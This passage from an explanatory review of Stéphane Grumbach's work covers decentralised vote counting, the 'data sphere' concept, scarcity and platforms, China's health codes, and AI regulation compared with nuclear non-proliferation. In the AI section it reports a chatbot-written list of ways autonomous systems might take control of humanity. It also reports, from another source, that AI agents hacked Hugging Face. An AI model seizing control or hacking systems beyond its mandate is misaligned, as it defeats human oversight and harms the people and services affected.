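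Grumbach and Riemann (2017), in *Secure and Trustable Distributed Aggregation based on Kademlia*, base their method on Kademlia, a way of organising a network without a central server that the file-sharing system BitTorrent also uses. Each computer has a binary number, and computers whose numbers start with the same digits count as close to each other. This arrangement makes it possible to add up votes in stages. Suppose that computers 00, 01, 10 and 11 hold the votes 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means yes. In a simple version of the count:

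1. Computers 00 and 01 exchange votes and get a subtotal of 1. Computers 10 and 11 do the same and get 2.
2. Each computer asks one from the other pair for its subtotal. All four now have the total, 3.

Each further step doubles the number of votes included, so 20 steps are enough for about a million voters.

This simple version isn't secure. Computer 00 learns how 01 voted, and in the last step a dishonest computer could misreport half of all the votes. Voters can guard against misreporting by asking several computers for the same subtotal and comparing the answers. In 2017, Grumbach and Riemann also published a protocol for online lotteries, which need a random draw that players can trust. An election is harder to run without a central authority, because someone still has to decide who is allowed to vote.

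## What does he say about data, AI and power between states?

From 2016 Grumbach wrote less about how platforms compete and more about what their data mean for states, the law and the environment, often with a specialist from another field. These papers are closer to essays than to his earlier papers, which proved theorems, and they usually propose an analogy without testing it.

### Data as a sphere

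In 2016 Grumbach and Jean-Sylvestre Bergé, a French law professor, published "La sphère des données et le droit" ("The data sphere and the law") in the Journal du droit international. They treat all the world's data as one system, like the hydrosphere, which is all the water on the planet. Their English summary in The Conversation, *We need new laws to regulate the world’s newest frontier*, compares the bit to the water molecule. People and machines produce data in small amounts, which collect in storage and processing centres and return in another form. For example, thousands of phones report their positions, and a data centre combines them into a traffic forecast for each driver.

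Bergé and Grumbach use the comparison to ask whether the data sphere needs its own body of international law, like those states have built for the sea, shared rivers, the atmosphere and outer space. They note that in many places Uber's drivers remained outside national labour law. They also point to a shift in economic power. In 2010 half of the ten most valuable companies were in energy, but by 2016 the top ten included six digital platforms and only one oil company, Exxon.

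The analogy works for describing stores and flows, but like the comparison with coal, it fails on scarcity. Diverting a river leaves less water for countries downstream, whereas copying data takes none away, so the law of shared rivers is a poor guide to data. Bergé and Grumbach write that digitised data pass into "the public realm, where everyone can have access". That contradicts Grumbach's own work on intermediation platforms, which gain their power from data that nobody else can see.

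Two years later, Bergé, Grumbach and Zeno-Zencovich (2018), in *The ‘Datasphere’, Data Flows beyond Control*, split the legal problem into where data are stored (data at rest), what others combine them with (data in motion) and what they make people do (data in action). In a meal delivery in Lyon, for example, the customer's address may sit on a server in Ireland, and the company combines it with traffic data and uses the result to send a courier down a particular street. A French law on data storage would cover only the storage of the address. Bergé and colleagues rely more on adapting traditional legal notions than the 2016 article's call for new laws would suggest.

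### How GEODE took up the idea

The GEODE project at Université Paris 8 is named after its subject, the geopolitics of the datasphere. Its director, Douzet (2020), wrote in *Du cyberespace à la datasphère* that Grumbach was the first to theorise the "sphère des données" (data sphere). She added that he did so in the framework of the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity has become a main force shaping the Earth.

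Douzet isn't an independent source, since Grumbach belongs to GEODE and had an article in the journal issue she was introducing. The definition she quotes comes from Grumbach's article with Bergé, who deserves part of the credit. The English word "datasphere" is also much older. Dan Simmons used it in his 1989 novel *Hyperion*, and Douglas Rushkoff used it in a 1994 book on the media. Bergé and Grumbach claimed only that they knew of no comprehensive study of the datasphere as a space that law might govern.

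GEODE also changed the concept. Bergé and Grumbach had defined the data sphere regardless of who controls the networks and services, and Bergé and colleagues distinguished it from cyberspace, which is mostly about networks and equipment. Douzet's definition includes the underlying technologies and their interactions with the physical and political world, which suits a project that studies control. GEODE's researchers map the routes that data can take between networks, and have used these maps to study how Iran prepared to cut its national network off from the rest of the world. Such a cutoff is easier when all of a country's foreign traffic passes through a few gateways, because the government has fewer to close. The researchers have also studied how Russia's territorial strategy was fragmenting networks in Crimea and the Donbas.

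Douzet sees "digital sovereignty" as an attempt to turn part of the datasphere into territory. Her example is Russia, which since 2012 has passed laws to keep citizens' data in the country, control the routes that data take and allow disconnection from the global internet. Bergé and Grumbach had asked a legal question about the datasphere, but the idea had since attracted military interest, and the French armed forces ministry had shortlisted GEODE for a "centre of excellence" label.

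### Does scarcity favour platforms?

In their 2018 paper, *Digital Revolution or Anthropocenic Feedback?*, Grumbach and Olivier Hamant, a plant biologist at ENS Lyon, ask whether the growing scarcity of resources, as well as the arrival of the technology, helped platforms spread.

Grumbach and Hamant compare sexual reproduction, which they call a "horizontal" strategy, to economies where people deal directly with one another through a platform instead of through a hierarchy. Some species can reproduce with or without sex. A water flea, for example, clones itself while food is plentiful, which is fast and copies a body that already works. When food runs short or the pond gets crowded, it can switch to sexual reproduction. This is slower, but it mixes the genes of two individuals, so the offspring vary and some may survive conditions that would kill a clone. Car-pooling is a good economic example.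 When fuel is expensive, a driver with empty seats and people who need a lift have a good reason to find each other.

From this similarity they infer that the end of abundance may have fuelled the rise of digital technology. They also predict that as the digital layer becomes more autonomous, it might help human industry reach homeostasis, the kind of self-regulation that keeps body temperature stable.

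The analogy suggests that scarcity makes sharing more attractive, but it doesn't show that scarcity produced the platforms. Water fleas evolved a response to crowding and hunger, and an economy would need some equivalent, such as rising prices. But Google was founded in 1998, when oil was unusually cheap, and Grumbach had earlier attributed the growth of platforms to network effects and plentiful venture capital. A better test would compare similar places to see whether platforms spread faster where resources were scarcer.

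Platforms also look flat only to their users. Water fleas interact without an intermediary, but an Uber driver and passenger depend on a company that sets the terms for both.

The prediction of homeostasis has the least support. A body keeps its temperature stable because overheating triggers sweating, which cools it. A digital economy would need a similar mechanism to cut its resource use whenever that use became excessive. Creutzig, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalization and the Anthropocene*, find that digitalisation has historically increased environmental impacts, both locally and worldwide, though that doesn't rule out a later change.

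Grumbach and Hamant returned to the subject in 2020 with *How humans may co-exist with Earth?*, which argues for "suboptimal systems". Hamant has developed this idea in later books, arguing that living things survive shocks because they are not optimised and keep some slack.

### China, climate and control

In a 2020 article in Hérodote, a French geopolitics journal, Grumbach extended his argument to states. As Douzet summarises it, the same kinds of tools that use data and algorithms to observe ecosystems and predict the climate can also follow people's movements, purchases and contacts in detail. Governments that have to reduce their societies' impact on the planet may therefore use such tools to steer people's behaviour. Grumbach saw this form of government emerging in parts of Asia, above all in China, and took the response to Covid-19 as an example of both its benefits and its dangers.

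China's health codes show how such a system works. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on test results, travel and possible contacts. A green code let the holder enter a station or a shop, while a red one could mean quarantine. Officials could restrict some people without closing a whole city, although China often closed whole cities anyway. In June 2022, two years after the article, officials in Zhengzhou misused the system by turning the codes of more than 1,300 people red. Many of them had been trying to recover frozen bank deposits, and the red codes kept them from travelling to protest. The authorities later punished five officials.

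Grumbach contrasts Western ideas of individual freedom with Chinese ideas of nature and the collective interest, which he traces to ancient philosophy. The contrast usefully corrects the assumption that every society weighs privacy the same way, and his eight years in Beijing gave him reason to take the Chinese view seriously. But it explains policy poorly. Taiwan shares much of that philosophical heritage and also used phone location to enforce quarantine, but its government answers to voters and independent courts. The difference in political institutions explains more about who can abuse such a system, and for how long.

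He developed the argument further in a book, *L'empire des algorithmes* ("The empire of algorithms"), which Armand Colin published in May 2022 with a subtitle describing it as a geopolitics of control in the age of the Anthropocene. According to the publisher's summary, the technologies themselves matter less than the social, economic and political changes they bring. Digital systems make it possible to control a growing share of people, machines and natural processes in real time. This creates new powers, forces governments to redefine their role and makes much human work obsolete. Because this is happening as societies have to adapt to a changing environment, Grumbach thinks the two changes can't be studied separately. He places both in the "great acceleration", the steep rise since the 1950s in many measures of human activity and its effects on the planet.

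Many trends have risen since the 1950s, so the fact that two of them rose together doesn't show that either caused the other. The stronger part of the thesis is that a society under environmental pressure will want more control, and that digital systems can supply it. But measuring a problem is easier than acting on it. Satellites have recorded deforestation for decades, yet it continues, mostly because of conflicts over who should bear the cost of stopping it. Better data can help enforce an agreement, but only after governments have reached one.

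Reviews of the book are hard to find, as are any replies by Grumbach to critics. Dunod's author page has a single press quotation, from the literary site Fabula, but it is about teaching literature and seems unrelated to the book.

### AI and the bomb

By 2024 Grumbach was less hopeful about control. He wrote *Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2024) with Giorgio Resta, a legal scholar, and Riccardo Torlone, a computer scientist, both at Roma Tre University, for an Italian database conference. They discuss systems that can perform tasks or make decisions without direct human intervention, and they conclude by naming three illusions:

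- that AI will make up for the human failure to deal with environmental problems;
- that the side with the most advanced AI will win wars for good;
- that a set of regulations can control AI.

Only the third is supported by much argument. But the first is a notable change of tone from his paper with Hamant, in which they hoped that digital systems might help stabilise the use of resources.

Grumbach and colleagues argue that countries choose regulations more by history and culture than by what works. They attribute to the United States an "almost religious faith in the virtues of free markets". Strong property rights and limited liability for what users post helped American start-ups grow into global oligopolies, and US AI policy in 2024 still relied on voluntary promises and the courts. Europe trusts regulators more than developers and hopes that other countries will copy its rules, while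 China gives its central government a larger role in making and enforcing rules. These differences do little harm when a problem is local, but they matter more when a dangerous system built in one country can affect all the others.

The paper's account of the law was slightly oversimplified even at the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went beyond principles by requiring companies to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which brought federal policy closer to the paper's description, but California passed its own law on the most advanced models in September 2025. In Europe, the AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay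 many of them until December 2027 or later. Grumbach and colleagues also say the Act gives end-users no rights they can act on, although the final text includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

For a global answer, they look to nuclear non-proliferation, which limits the number of countries that hold the bomb. It rests on unequal rights, but they call it a practical success because nobody has used the bomb in a conflict since 1945. That is the wrong measure, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970 and deterrence explains the absence of nuclear war at least as well. The number of nuclear powers is better evidence. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 of them by the 1970s, and today there are nine.

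Grumbach and colleagues leave open whether the same policy could work for AI, but they observe that AI is harder to verify than tangible technologies, and this is a serious obstacle. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. International inspectors can weigh these materials, seal them and watch them with cameras, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. They can also measure enrichment, which is usually 3 to 5 per cent for reactor fuel and about 90 per cent for weapons. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Someone can copy it without leaving a gap in any inventory, and a hospital and an army may use the same model. Several companies also publish their models for anyone to download.

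Non-proliferation is more plausible for the means of making AI. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors could count chips or monitor data centres. Such checks might slow the spread of the most expensive systems, but they couldn't recall models already in circulation.

The paper's own contrast between the bomb and AI raises a further difficulty. A bomb "will not decide by itself to explode", whereas an autonomous system might act without anyone's order. Limiting AI to a few powers reduces the number of governments that could misuse it, but it doesn't make those powers' own systems safer. Grumbach and colleagues expect that limited proliferation would keep the damage contained. That is reasonable for deliberate misuse by a small state, but less so for a system that can act across networks by itself.

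The paper also addresses how autonomous systems "think" by listing nine ways they might take control of humanity, from manipulating information to monopolising energy and food. ChatGPT wrote the list in December 2023, according to a footnote. The list is a playful device and not evidence, because a chatbot trained on human writing will repeat science fiction plots when asked for them.

Politics has since moved closer to the paper's concerns. Pajot (2026), in *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, reports that the large AI companies now jointly call for a pause and for regulation, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage. An AI non-proliferation policy would be especially vulnerable to capture, since it would protect whoever was already ahead. In October 2026, Puel (2026),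 in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, presented the French foreign minister's account of an unprecedented sequence of events on AI at the UN Security Council. The council's five permanent members are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they are far from equal in AI, so that group would not be an obvious model for a group of recognised AI powers.

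### Belief as a formal language

In his latest known public statement, the December 2025 interview *Between Formal Systems and Belief Systems*, Grumbach uses his early research to explain why states fail to understand each other. He thinks political systems are limited in what they can express, as query languages are. Their beliefs work like unspoken axioms that people rarely question and often don't notice, and these beliefs determine what a government can conceive. In his view, when two countries go to war, each therefore acts on beliefs that it takes to be true and the other cannot accept.

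The comparison treats two different limits as one. A language determines what one can say, while axioms determine what follows from it. Beijing and Taipei can both say "Taiwan is a separate country", but they disagree about whether it is true. Most conflicts between states are like this, so axioms fit them better than a query language does. Expressive power is a better comparison for cases where a concept is missing. For example, the 2016 article on the data sphere argued that the law had categories for seas and territories but none for data as a space.

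In database theory, moreover, the limits are proved as theorems, and theorists can work out the trade-offs of removing them. Grumbach offers no comparable measure for politics, where people can also change their beliefs without anyone redesigning the system.

He is pessimistic about relations between states. He says the belief 25 years ago that all nations would converge on one political model was "deeply naïve", and that his ties to both Europe and East Asia kept him from fully sharing it. He had long feared that nation-states would fail to manage environmental problems together and that the resulting disorder could lead to war, even a global one. In his account, a political system declines when it can no longer manage its complexity. Disorder builds, the system becomes less able to adapt, and each failure makes the next more likely.

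His remedy is to govern less by command and prediction, and more by shaping feedback and adapting to what happens. He gives no example, but a carbon tax can illustrate the difference. Governing by command, a state could order every factory to cut its emissions by 10 per cent. Using feedback, it might raise the tax by €5 a tonne each year that national emissions exceed the target, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The government doesn't have to predict how each factory will respond, because the tax keeps rising until national emissions fall to the target.

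However, somebody still has to choose the target, and feedback can be as coercive as a command. China's health codes were a feedback system, and so are the ratings a platform uses to discipline its drivers. There is also no government above states to set the rule. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer suggests that states can manage without one, but it combines command with feedback. It requires countries to phase out harmful chemicals, and its members review the limits at least every four years using new scientific evidence.
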